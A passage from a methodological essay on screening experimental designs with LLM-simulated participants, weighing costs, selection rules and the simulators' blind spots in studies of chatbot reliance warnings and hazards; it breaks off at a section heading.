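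Keeping the five designs with the largest simulated effects fixes the cost in advance and assumes only that the simulator ranks the designs roughly correctly. However, the team will test five designs whether ten of them work or none do, and a trivial difference may decide which design takes fifth place. Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they look, and that only comparisons with human data from the same field can show by how much. They suggest that labs publish how they used models to choose designs, along with the human results.

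A threshold rule keeps every design whose simulated effect exceeds a set value, such as d = 0.2. The number of designs kept can then vary with how many look promising, but the simulator has to get the size of the effects right as well as their order. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, compared simulated and human responses to news headlines and found that the raw simulation recovered only 39% of the human treatment effect. With that bias, a true effect of about 0.51 would appear as 0.2 in the simulation, so the team would drop every design with a true effect between 0.2 and 0.51. GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments were about twice the human effects. With that bias, the same threshold would keep designs with a true effect of only about 0.1.

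The team could correct the scale before applying the threshold. Persson and colleagues at Spotify used human data to learn which human response goes with each simulated one, and this closed the gap. The correction rests on two assumptions. First, once the team knows a person's characteristics and simulated response, the person's condition must not help predict their human response. Second, the relationship between simulated and human responses must be the same in the new study as in the data used for the correction. A warning that works because of its colour breaks the first assumption if the simulator receives only text. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new treatments, where simulation could help most, because nobody can verify them without human outcomes.

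A team with several simulators could instead test the designs on which the simulators disagree. Human tests are most informative there if agreement is a sign of accuracy. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, such as all predicting that an effective interactive warning does nothing. Designs with mixed predictions also aren't especially likely to work, so this rule is better for learning about the simulators than for finding a good warning. A more cautious version drops a design only if every simulator ranks it low.

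The least risky rule is to use simulated results only to decide the order of testing. If the team eventually tests all 20 designs, a poor simulator can only delay its results. In the running example, four designs work, and two of them are among the five with the largest simulated effects. Testing in random order, the team would find its first working design after 4.2 tests on average. If it starts with those five, the average falls to 2. Finding all four takes 16.8 tests on average in random order and 15.7 in the simulated order, so a team that needs to find them all saves almost no time.

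Testing in stages also requires more control participants, because people recruited in March may differ from those recruited in June and each batch therefore needs its own control group. Testing 20 designs in four batches of five takes 24 arms, compared with 21 if all the designs share one control. Duckworth and Milkman suggest that future megastudies could use early human results to assign more participants to promising treatments. A team could similarly start with the simulated ranking and replace it with one based on human data as results arrive. However, Duckworth and Milkman note that many partner organisations have struggled even to assign people evenly across many conditions.

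### What the screen saves

The full study has 21 arms of 393 people and costs $82,530 at $10 per person. Running only the control and the five chosen designs costs $23,580, so the screen saves $58,950, or 71%.

The saving is larger if the team corrects for multiple comparisons, which Duckworth and Milkman consider necessary in studies with many treatments. Dividing the 5% significance threshold equally among 20 comparisons raises the required sample to about 747 people per arm, at a total cost of $156,870. With five comparisons, the study needs 584 people per arm and costs $35,040. The team has to correct only for the five designs it tests on people, because it chose them without using any human data from the study.

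Testing fewer designs also reduces the winner's curse, the tendency for the best result in a study to be partly luck. If all the designs were equally good, the best of 20 would appear about 0.09 standard deviations better than it really was, and the best of five about 0.06.

The $10 per person is invented, but actual payments are similar. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers paid people on the recruitment platform Prolific $7 for a roughly 30-minute experiment preregistered in June 2025. At $7 per person, the screen would save about $41,000, before any platform fees.

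Simulating all 21 conditions costs much less than one human arm. The 200 personas give 42,000 answers. Suppose each prompt contains 150 words and the model writes 430 words of reasoning, the median in Hazra and colleagues' tests. That makes about 24 million words, or roughly 32 million tokens (the words and word fragments that companies bill for). At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the run costs about $650. It would cost as much as one human arm if the price were about $120 per million tokens. Simulated conversations cost more because the program usually resends the earlier messages with each turn. Staff time for building and checking the simulation may cost more than running the model.

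A team that doesn't want to drop any designs can still save some money. In Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, the simulation supplies only the predicted direction of the effect. An ordinary two-sided test divides its 5% false positive rate equally between increases and decreases. Benomar and colleagues assign more of it to the predicted direction, which makes an effect easier to detect there and harder to detect in the other direction. They control the split with a number λ between 0 and 1:

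- The predicted direction gets (1 + λ)/2 of the 5%, and the opposite direction gets the rest.
- If the prediction is right, the test has at least (1 + λ)/2 of the power of a test that looks only in that direction.
- If the prediction is wrong, the test keeps at least 1 − λ of the power of the ordinary two-sided test.

With λ = 0.8 and a correct prediction, the team needs about 322 people per arm for 80% power. Testing all 20 designs would then cost $67,620, a saving of $14,910. If a warning actually increased reliance by d = 0.2, the study would have only a 48% chance of detecting the increase. The method can save at most about 21%, because a fully one-sided test still needs 309 people per arm. It is also of limited use for warnings, because the team can guess the direction of their effect without a simulator. It would be more useful for a treatment that could plausibly increase or decrease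 reliance, such as a chatbot that expresses sympathy.

### How often the best design survives

Whether the top five include the best design depends on the correlation, r, between the designs' simulated effects and their true effects in people. Suppose both sets of effects follow a normal distribution. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a design's true effect exceeds the average. Its simulated effect, on the same kind of scale, will be rz plus random error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A quarter of designs score above 0.674, so the probability that this one survives a top-quarter cut is:

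P(survives) = Φ((rz − 0.674) / √(1 − r²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best of 20 designs is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives that design's chance of reaching the top five, and the number of designs the team would have to keep to have about a 90% chance of including it.

| Correlation between simulated and true effects | Chance that the best design is in the top five | Designs to keep for a 90% chance | Cost of testing them and a control |
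|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91% | 5 | $23,580 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 12 | $51,090 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 15 | $62,880 |
| 0 | 25% | 18 | $74,670 |

A simulator with a correlation of 0.81 across experiments on different subjects might have a correlation of only about 0.42 among 20 similar warnings, which would give the best warning a 55% chance of survival. Designs that are good but not the best are less likely to survive. One that is one standard deviation above average has a 58% chance at r = 0.8 and a 42% chance at r = 0.5. The formula also assumes the simulator's errors are random. If the simulator does not respond to interactive warnings, for instance, it could rank all of them near the bottom even if its overall correlation is high.

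The drug industry has long used this kind of screen. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though companies could make and test candidate molecules far more cheaply. They used the same correlation model. They found that when few candidates are any good, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screen's results and results in patients can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates screened. If the correlation is very low, screening more candidates hardly helps.

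Scannell and Bosley suspect that researchers stopped using the most accurate laboratory and animal models once those had led to successful treatments, and moved on to diseases that had only worse models. Managers could also easily report how many molecules they had tested, but could at best make an educated guess about a screen's accuracy. This history is a hypothesis, but the same problem could easily arise with simulated participants. A team can report that it simulated 1,000 warnings without knowing whether the simulated effects correlate with human effects at 0.5 or 0.2.

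The drug figures don't carry over directly to the warning study. Scannell and Bosley modelled searches in which one candidate in 100, or one in 100,000, would succeed, and they say the numbers would differ if success were common. In the warning study, the five kept designs would on average be 1.27r standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If the team had a model draft 200 warnings and kept the top five, this would rise to 2.34r. To cancel the benefit of this tenfold increase in candidates, r would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.27, a much larger drop than the 0.1 for drugs. The larger search would also be more likely to drop the best design, which at r = 0.5 would have only a 25% chance of reaching the top five out of 200.

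Teams can also compensate for a weak screen by adding more screens, but this can cause them to miss more good candidates. Scannell and Bosley calculated how many candidates a company would need to examine to find one success if each screen passed only the top tenth. One screen with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 candidates. Two in a row at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70, because each additional screen rejected more good candidates. A team with three simulators should therefore not require a design to pass all three.

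Averaging the simulators' results predicts human effects better than using one simulator, provided their errors differ. If each of three simulators correlates at 0.5 with human effects and at 0.3 with each of the other two, their average correlates at 0.68 with human effects. If the simulators instead correlate at 0.8 with one another, their average correlates at only 0.54 with human effects. Forecasts from colleagues may therefore add more than a third language model would.

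### When a dropped design still deserves a test

The table above gives the chance of losing a good design, but the team also needs to know how much that loss matters. Let p be the probability that a design works, given its simulated result. Let V be the value of finding that it works, and C the cost of one more arm. The team should test the design if:

p × V > C

A screen with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8 keeps 60% of the designs that work and drops 80% of those that don't. The correlation model gives roughly these figures when r is between 0.5 and 0.6. If 20% of designs work, the screen wrongly drops 8% of all designs (0.2 × 0.4) and rightly drops 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A dropped design therefore has an 11% chance of working (0.08 / 0.72).

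An arm costs $3,930, so testing a dropped design is worthwhile if the finding is worth more than about $35,000. A study with 80% power misses one in five real effects, which raises that threshold to about $44,000.

A design that passes the screen has a 43% chance of working and is worth testing if the finding is worth more than about $9,000. If we ignore power, the screen changes the team's decision only when a finding is worth between about $9,000 and $35,000. No design is worth testing below that range, while above it they all are, and the simulation can only help set the order.

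The value of a finding depends on what the team already has. If the team will deploy only one warning, a second effective warning is worth only its improvement over the first. The team could estimate V by asking how much it would pay for a warning that prevents half a wrong answer per person. A rough estimate is enough to tell whether V is closer to $5,000 or $500,000.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of candidates that work. The next table uses the same sensitivity and specificity and again leaves out the adjustment for power.

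| Designs that work | Chance that a kept design works | Chance that a dropped design works | Value needed to test a kept design | Value needed to test a dropped design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% | $5,200 | $11,800 |
| 20% | 43% | 11% | $9,200 | $35,400 |
| 5% | 14% | 3% | $28,800 | $153,300 |

Hullman and colleagues argue that low base rates limit what screening can achieve. Researchers want a screen when there are many possible designs and few of them work, but then most designs that pass will be false positives. At a base rate of 5%, the screen nearly triples the success rate, yet the team would still have to test about seven kept designs for each one that works. Each dropped design is also less worth testing, since almost none of them work.

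Small effects add to the problem. Many social science studies look for effects equivalent to a correlation of 0.1 to 0.35 between treatment and outcome, or roughly d = 0.2 to 0.75. The team's minimum of d = 0.2 is at the bottom of that range, where even a small bias in the simulator can mislead them. Hullman and colleagues cite simulated social interactions by Manning and colleagues in which the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

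How much the candidate designs differ matters as much as their average effect. At r = 0.5, the true effects of the five kept designs are on average 0.64 standard deviations better than a typical candidate's. If the standard deviation is d = 0.05, the improvement is about d = 0.03, or less than a tenth of a wrong answer per person. If it is d = 0.2, the improvement is about a third of a wrong answer per person. The team will therefore gain more from screening 20 different kinds of warning than 20 wordings of the same one, as long as the simulator can predict responses to all of them.

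### When the effect or the condition is harmful

Suppose the 20 conditions are hazards, such as different ways a chatbot might persuade people to reveal personal data. V is then the harm the team could prevent by finding that a hazard is real. For a service with a million users, $35,000 is less than four cents per user. With the screen described above, almost any serious hazard in a widely used product would be worth testing with real participants, even if the simulation showed no effect.

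A team looking for a good warning can stop when it finds one, but a team looking for hazards has to keep going, because learning that flattery makes people disclose more doesn't protect them from false urgency. Testing only the five hazards that rank highest in simulation is therefore a poor rule, since the sixth may be just as harmful as the fifth. It is safer to test every hazard whose simulated effect passes a low threshold with real participants, or to use the simulation only to set the order of testing.

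However, every test with real participants exposes them to a hazard, so the team would expose 5,895 fewer people by testing five hazards instead of 20. Protecting people is a common argument for simulation. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) mentions stress tests of social media platforms where experiments on real users would be impractical or unethical. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (2025) lists studies unsuitable for people among the uses of simulated samples.

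Screening with simulated participants protects real participants unevenly, because it removes the conditions that look harmless and keeps those with the largest predicted harm. Researchers could also exclude the most dangerous conditions, but they would then have no human evidence on the hazards that matter most.

The decision rule can include the harm to participants. Let H be the harm to each participant if the hazard is real, in the same units as V, and n the number of people exposed. The expected harm is p × n × H, so the team should run the test only if:

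p × V > C + p × n × H

Dividing by p gives V > C/p + nH. If the harm to each of 393 participants is equivalent to $50, testing a hazard with an 11% chance of being real is justified if finding it is worth more than about $55,000, compared with $35,000 when harm to participants isn't counted. If V is less than nH, the test would do more expected harm than it could prevent, whatever p is. An ethics board will also set limits that no benefit to future users can override, such as a cap on how severely a study may affect any one person.

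The team can reduce n by looking for large harms first. Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 with 80% power takes 63 people per arm. If a harm of that size appears, the team can stop without exposing the other 330. It can also begin with a milder version of the hazard, though a null result would then be weak evidence about the full version.

Dropping a condition that poses a real hazard from the study spares 393 participants who would have consented and been debriefed. If the team then releases the chatbot, its users will face the same hazard without consent or debriefing.

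## How a screen discards effects that people would show

The survival chances in the last section assumed that a simulator's errors are random, so that a good warning scores badly only by bad luck. But errors can also be systematic. For some kinds of treatment or outcome, a simulator may show no effect, or far too small an effect, where people would respond. Designs that use those treatments or outcomes will score badly however often the team repeats the simulation.

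### What a blind spot costs

Let b be the share of the working conditions that lie in the blind spot, and m the share of the other working conditions that the screen misses. If the screen drops everything in the blind spot, then:

miss rate = b + (1 − b) × m

The miss rate can't fall below b, no matter how well the simulator ranks everything else. If b is 0.5, improving the simulator so that m falls from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the miss rate only from 70% to 55%.

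Suppose that 15 of the team's 20 designs are notices and five are interruptions, such as a Submit button that stays locked for five seconds. Two notices and two interruptions work, each with an effect of d = 0.2. A simulated participant receives a description of the locked button but doesn't have to wait, so the simulator gives all five interruptions an effect of zero. It doubles the effect of the two working notices to 0.4, wrongly gives four useless notices an effect of 0.1, and correctly gives the other nine an effect of zero. The top five designs are the two working notices and three useless ones, so the screen misses half of the working designs even though it ranks the notices almost perfectly.

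Simulated and true effects correlate at 0.95 among the 15 notices, so a team that validated its simulator on notices alone would be very satisfied with it. Across all 20 designs, the correlation is 0.58. At that correlation, the random-error formula from the last section gives each working design about a 73% chance of passing the screen. The actual chance is 100% for working notices and roughly zero for working interruptions.

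Simulating more participants makes this worse. Because the team always keeps five designs, an interruption can still be selected by luck. With 200 simulated participants per design, answering independently, each working interruption has about a 7% chance of selection. With 2,000, it has almost none, because the larger sample more reliably ranks the four useless notices above it. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* gives a real example of a larger sample doing little to reduce bias. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error in a set of opinion questions from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

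A high correlation in a validation study doesn't rule out a large blind spot. If the true effects average zero, a simulator that predicts two thirds of treatments perfectly and predicts no effect for the other third will have a correlation of √(2/3), or 0.82, with the true effects, as long as the blind spot covers large and small effects alike. GPT-4's correlation in the 70 survey experiments was 0.81. Random errors spread evenly over all the treatments could produce the same correlation, so a team can't tell from it which kind of simulator they have.

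Accuracy on individual answers is even weaker evidence that simulated participants will reproduce experimental effects. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted 72% of held-out answers, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. Yet they replicated only about half of the experimental effects tested. The original effects may explain some of these failures, since Hullman and colleagues note that the human participants also failed to reproduce some known results.

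The simulated result carries no information about a design in the blind spot, so a low score leaves the design's chance of working at the base rate of 20% instead of lowering it to 11%. Testing a dropped interruption would therefore be worthwhile if the finding were worth more than about $19,650, compared with $35,400 for a typical dropped design.

### Small changes in wording

Candidate warnings often differ by only a few words, but those words may change the meaning completely. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to such changes as people do. They started from a 2023 study in which Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and people's ratings, which seemed to favour simulation.

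Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 of the scenarios, changing the meaning but keeping the wording similar. For example, in a scenario where a person cuts off an elder's beard, "to shame him" became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical. Four models rated both sets, with ten runs per query. One was CENTAUR, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

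On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, because people's ratings changed a great deal and the models' ratings did not.

| | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
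| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48 among people, but only from −3.90 to −3.82 in GPT-4o-mini. When someone who found an expensive briefcase looked for its key instead of its owner, people no longer approved, but the model's rating rose slightly.

The evidence is weaker for the two models that came closest to people. With only 30 scenarios, the gap between their correlations and the human correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A second analysis did find a significant difference between each model and people. It tested whether the same line could describe how ratings of the reworded scenarios related to ratings of the originals for both.

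Schröder and colleagues attribute the result to how models learn. Training on text should lead a model to give similar responses to similar strings of words, and two sentences that differ by one letter are similar strings even if their meanings differ. They also cite a proof by Van Rooij and colleagues, which implies that an efficiently trained model must fail to match people on some inputs. The proof doesn't show whether any warning is among those inputs.

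The experiment is a harsh test in some ways. Many of the reworded scenarios are absurd, the models saw examples of rated scenarios first, and none played a persona. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would very probably notice that the beard scenario now describes a shave. The result is still a reason to be suspicious when a simulator gives nearly the same score to two warnings that are worded similarly but differ in meaning, because the screen will then keep both or drop both.

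Models can also respond strongly to changes that shouldn't matter. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) gave models the same information about survey respondents in a different order, and overall estimates of public opinion sometimes changed by 10 percentage points or more. Keeping the order fixed in all 21 conditions removes most of this problem when a team compares them. If the order varies, it could easily affect the results more than the difference between two warnings does.

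### Beliefs that barely move

A model can understand a message and still simulate too small a reaction to it. Shao and colleagues found this in the first of their two climate experiments, which used six questions to measure what participants believed about other Americans' views on fighting global warming. A message about public support raised these beliefs by 0.351 standard deviations in people but by only 0.065 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, less than a fifth as much.

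Five models answered these questions, and the simulated effects ranged from −0.075 to 0.197. A screen that kept messages with a simulated effect of at least 0.2 would have dropped this one whichever model the team used. Averaging the models' results or taking a vote among them would not have prevented this, because all five erred in the same direction.

The usual checks would have missed that Sonnet got the average change in beliefs wrong. Sonnet matched people's near-zero change in intentions, which was the main outcome. As with people, the simulated participants who had most underestimated public support raised their beliefs the most, and at nearly the human rate (0.162 standard deviations per unit of misperception, compared with 0.182).

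Shao and colleagues preregistered the experiment but listed average belief change as a descriptive outcome, and they gave it prominence only after seeing the results. The finding also concerns only one message. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall, because its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.237 to 0.337.

How much such a miss matters depends on the outcome a team cares about. The message changed what people believed about others but not what they intended to do, so a team interested only in intentions would have lost nothing by dropping it. But a warning about a chatbot may work by changing how often people think the chatbot is wrong. If simulated participants barely change such beliefs, the simulation would underestimate the effect of all warnings that work this way.

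The change may have been small because each persona contained the participant's earlier answers and the model stayed close to them. But leaving those answers out may give the simulation the wrong starting point. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) simulated social media debates, and every model failed to reproduce participants' initial opinions. When the models weren't given the real initial opinions, the simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from the human changes.

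### No mistakes to prevent

Simulated participants who know the right answers make few mistakes for a warning to prevent. Suppose people adopt four wrong answers out of ten, and a good warning prevents 0.5 of those four, or an eighth. If simulated participants adopt only 0.3 wrong answers, even a warning that prevented every mistake would have an effect of only 0.3. One that prevented an eighth of them would have an effect of about 0.04, which the team would probably dismiss as noise.

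Simulating more participants can help in this case. If every warning prevents the same fraction of mistakes in simulation as in people, the designs stay in the right order, and a very large simulated sample can recover it. But the simulated differences between designs are so small that a bias of 0.05 wrong answers, for instance from a more careful persona in one condition, could easily reverse the order. If simulated participants never make the mistake, even a very large sample can't rank the designs.

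The same problem hides hazards. If simulated users never believe a chatbot's false claims, a more persuasive version will look as harmless as the ordinary one. Kuric and colleagues warn that inflated correctness in tests of web pages would give design teams a false sense of security. A safety team could similarly conclude that its chatbot needs no warning.

Simulated participants can also lack the biases that a treatment acts on. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports that GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and introduced its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings about a method for inferring people's writing preferences. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' choices in economic tasks fitted theories of rational behaviour better than people's choices did. A safeguard that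 corrects an irrational habit, or a manipulative design that exploits one, will appear to have no effect when tested on participants who don't have the habit.

### Tiredness, habit and emotion

Simulated participants don't get tired, and they don't stop noticing a warning after nine appearances. Writing "You have ten minutes" in the prompt puts no time pressure on the model.

Simulated participants do not tire, which lets researchers use longer questionnaires and is regarded by some as an advantage. It is a drawback for a screen because some safeguards are designed for tired or hurried people. For example, a warning that changes its appearance every few questions could keep people's attention where a fixed one loses it. In the simulation, the fixed warning does not lose its effect on the model, so the changing one shows no benefit. Conversely, a long, detailed warning may do well in simulation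 but fail with people who stop reading it.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. Schröder and colleagues cite Aharoni and colleagues, who found that people could recognise GPT-4's moral evaluations partly by their lower emotional engagement. They also cite Bowers and colleagues, who argue that CENTAUR can behave implausibly because it doesn't have the limits of human cognition. Neither group tested whether a treatment that depends on emotion or fatigue loses its effect in simulation. Such a loss is reasonable to expect given how the simulation works, but its size is unknown.

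There is better evidence that simulated participants can miss interactions, such as when a warning helps only people who are rushed. GPT-4 reproduced interactions less often than main effects in Cui and colleagues' experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) puts GPT-4's success rate for interactions at 46% to 63%. Interactions are also harder to establish in people, so some of these failures may reflect errors in the original studies.

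Repeated exposure is easier to investigate than emotion because many human studies show participants the same warning several times. A team could use data from those studies to check whether the warning's effect fades with repetition, and whether it also fades in the simulation.

### Effects that differ between groups

Suppose half of the participants are new to chatbots and half are experienced. A warning reduces reliance by d = 0.5 among the new users but annoys the experienced users, which increases their reliance by 0.1. On average, the warning reduces reliance by 0.2, so it works. If the simulator exaggerates the experienced users' reaction to 0.5, the two effects cancel and the screen drops the design.

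Opposite effects can also cancel out among real people, as Shao and colleagues point out. A warning that helped new users by 0.3 and harmed experienced users by 0.3 would have no average effect. Dropping it would be right only if the company had to show it to every user. A screen that records only the average would not reveal the option of showing it only to new users.

Most of the evidence that simulators misjudge particular groups comes from surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), finds that digital twins are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Kennedy, Shor and Austin found that accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. These results contradict the hope that simulation would be most useful for people who are hard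 to recruit.

Accurate overall results can hide these errors. In Verasight's study of digital twins, the average error was 6.6 percentage points overall, but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that Verasight's first test came within four points on familiar political questions, while errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Human figures for very small groups are also noisy, which may explain part of the 30-point error.

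The errors go in different directions. Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight found that its model pulled every party group towards an even split. The two used different simulators and questions, so both findings can be true. A team therefore can't assume that correcting its own simulation by shrinking the differences between groups will improve it.

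Most of this evidence concerns opinions, not responses to a treatment. If a simulator overestimates new users' trust in a chatbot equally with and without a warning, the error cancels out when the team subtracts one trust score from the other to estimate the warning's effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects were about equally accurate for different demographic groups. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, however, none of the group differences they found in people appeared. The survey results are a reason for caution when screening a warning meant for a small or vulnerable group, but they do not show that a screen would misjudge it.

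### Models trained to be careful and agreeable

After a chat model learns from a large body of text, instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests, and safety training teaches it to avoid harmful or false answers. Both are meant to produce a helpful and careful assistant, but the team then asks it to play people who are careless, stubborn or easily fooled.

If the training carries over into these roles, simulated participants will make too few mistakes and give away too little private information. Hazards would then look harmless, and safeguards would have little to prevent. Agreeableness could instead make warnings look more effective than they are, because a participant who follows every instruction will obey every warning. One simulator could easily have both faults, so that its participants make few mistakes in the control condition and too readily obey warnings that tell them to do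 something.

Parts of this account have empirical support. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects reproduced in Cui and colleagues' study fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to training that makes models cautious. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without that training, and sensitive topics may also be harder to simulate for other reasons. Lyman and colleagues' finding that assistant training suppresses minority opinions is more direct evidence, although it concerns opinions rather than behaviour in an experiment.

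In the moral ratings that Schröder and colleagues published, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were also more extreme than people's. On the original scenarios, people's average ratings were 2.9 points from neutral and GPT-4o-mini's were 3.8, on a scale that ends at 4. The model rated bad behaviour lower and good behaviour higher than people did, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. Ratings so close to the end of the scale leave little room for a treatment to strengthen them.

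Further training on human data may not solve the problem. CENTAUR was trained on millions of human responses, yet the new wording changed its ratings only slightly more than it changed those of the Llama model it was built from. Its training data came from other experiments, and data closer to the task might have helped more.

Safety training may make simulated users more resistant to persuasion or less willing to disclose secrets than real users, but this remains conjecture. Testing it would require running the same human study on one model before and after the training. If either difference appeared only afterwards, the training would be the likely cause.

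### Why exaggerated effects do not prevent misses

One argument for screening is that simulators usually exaggerate effects rather than miss them. GPT-4's predicted effects in the 70 survey experiments were about twice as large as the human ones, and in Cui and colleagues' study it often produced significant effects where people had shown none. Screening with such a simulator would waste money on testing useless warnings, but it seems unlikely to discard a good one.

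The reply is somewhat persuasive if the team keeps every design that meets a low threshold. Exaggeration then provides a safety margin. If the simulator doubles every effect, a warning with a true effect of 0.1 meets a threshold of 0.2. The same margin would apply to any hazard whose effect the simulator exaggerates.

But a simulator can exaggerate effects on average and still miss many of them. In the example of notices and interruptions, the 20 simulated effects average 0.06, half again as large as the true average of 0.04. The simulator produces four false effects and misses two of the four designs that work. Lowering the threshold would admit more useless notices before it admitted an interruption with a simulated effect of zero.

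When the number of places is fixed, exaggerating some effects can cause a screen to miss others. Suppose a simulator doubles the effects of familiar warnings and halves those of unfamiliar ones. A familiar warning with a true effect of 0.1 scores 0.2, while an unfamiliar one with a true effect of 0.3 scores 0.15, so the weaker warning ranks higher and can take the stronger one's place. With these errors, a familiar warning outranks an unfamiliar one whenever its true effect is more than a quarter of the unfamiliar warning's.

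Correcting for the average exaggeration doesn't help a screen that ranks designs, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. If the screen uses a threshold instead, the correction can do harm, because it further lowers the score of a design that the simulator already underestimated.

The evidence that simulators overestimate the effects of familiar treatments and underestimate those of new ones is suggestive. Lehr and colleagues found that ChatGPT simulated known results but had little success with highly novel data. In surveys, Verasight's simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Both comparisons show that accuracy falls with novelty, but they don't establish the direction of the errors. Such a bias is plausible because published studies tend to report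 treatments that worked, so a model's training data will contain more about the successes of familiar warnings than about their failures.

The team can limit the displacement by ranking notices and interruptions separately. If it tests the three top-ranked notices and two of the five interruptions, chosen at random, it still includes both good notices. It also has a 70% chance of testing at least one interruption that works, and the human study costs the same. The two interruptions replace useless notices in this example, but they could replace good ones if more notices worked. The team also has to suspect that the simulation misses the effects of interruptions, which it can't learn from the simulated results alone.

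## Tests in studies of reliance, privacy, persuasion and mental health

Researchers can find out what a simulator misses only by comparing it with people under the same conditions. Few such comparisons exist for safety questions, and most date from 2026. None of the researchers dropped a condition because of a simulation, but most published enough numbers to work out which conditions a simulated screen would have kept.

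### Relying on an answer before checking it

People often decide whether to use a chatbot's answer before they can check it. In Rel-A.I. (2025), Zhou and colleagues showed 50 people questions with the first few words of an AI agent's answer. People chose either to rely on the agent's full answer or to look up the answer themselves. The opening words sounded certain, fairly confident or unsure, and the questions covered five subjects. Depending on the subject, people relied on certain-sounding answers 83% to 90% of the time and on unsure ones 6% to 15% of the time.

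In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) put the same 90 questions to seven open models. For four of the models, they recorded the probability each model assigned to relying on the answer and averaged it over both orders of the two options. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many percentage points more often people or models relied on an answer that sounded certain than on one that sounded unsure.

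| | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.5 | 75.0 | 82.9 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.7 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.0 | 59.2 | 0.1 | 21.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 54.3 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small | 29.7 | 25.4 | 38.1 | 40.0 | 26.1 |

If a team had simulated confident wording with any of the three Qwen models and kept only the subject areas where the wording raised reliance by at least 10 points, it would have dropped law. Among people, confident wording raised reliance in law by 76 points. The Qwen models looked up almost every legal answer, even when the agent sounded certain.

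Validating a model on one subject can mislead researchers about its results on another. Qwen 32B's effect on college maths was within two points of the human effect, but it showed no effect on philosophy, where people showed the largest effect in the study. Wang and Hu did not measure whether the models knew the answers themselves, so the reason for the difference between maths and philosophy is unclear.

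A correlation would not have shown the problem. Qwen 32B's ranking of all 15 combinations of subject and wording correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking, but a rule that ignores the subject and gives each kind of wording its average human reliance rate reaches 0.94. Most of the correlation comes from people relying more on confident answers than on unsure ones.

The subject made much less difference to people, about 4.6 points on average. Mistral Small came closest to matching these differences but was still off by 8.3 points, so assuming the subject made no difference would have been more accurate. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would have been off by about 3.5 points.

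Only eight of the 30 comparisons between subjects had a reliable direction in people. Qwen 7B got seven of those directions right. Mistral Small had the smallest errors but got only four right, the fewest of any model. All eight compare maths or algebra with a humanities subject, so any simulator that favours maths will do well. When Wang and Hu rearranged the subject labels in all 120 possible ways, 12 arrangements did at least as well as Qwen 7B.

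In Phi 3.5 mini, a small Microsoft model, adding varied personas cut the error in absolute reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in subject differences from 10.3 to 17.2.

This evidence comes from one human study with 50 participants. Zhou and colleagues did not publish individual choices or say which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The models date from 2024, and none was a frontier model at the time. A current model could easily do better, but a team would need human data from every subject area it cares about to find out.

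### Privacy controls, notices and web pages

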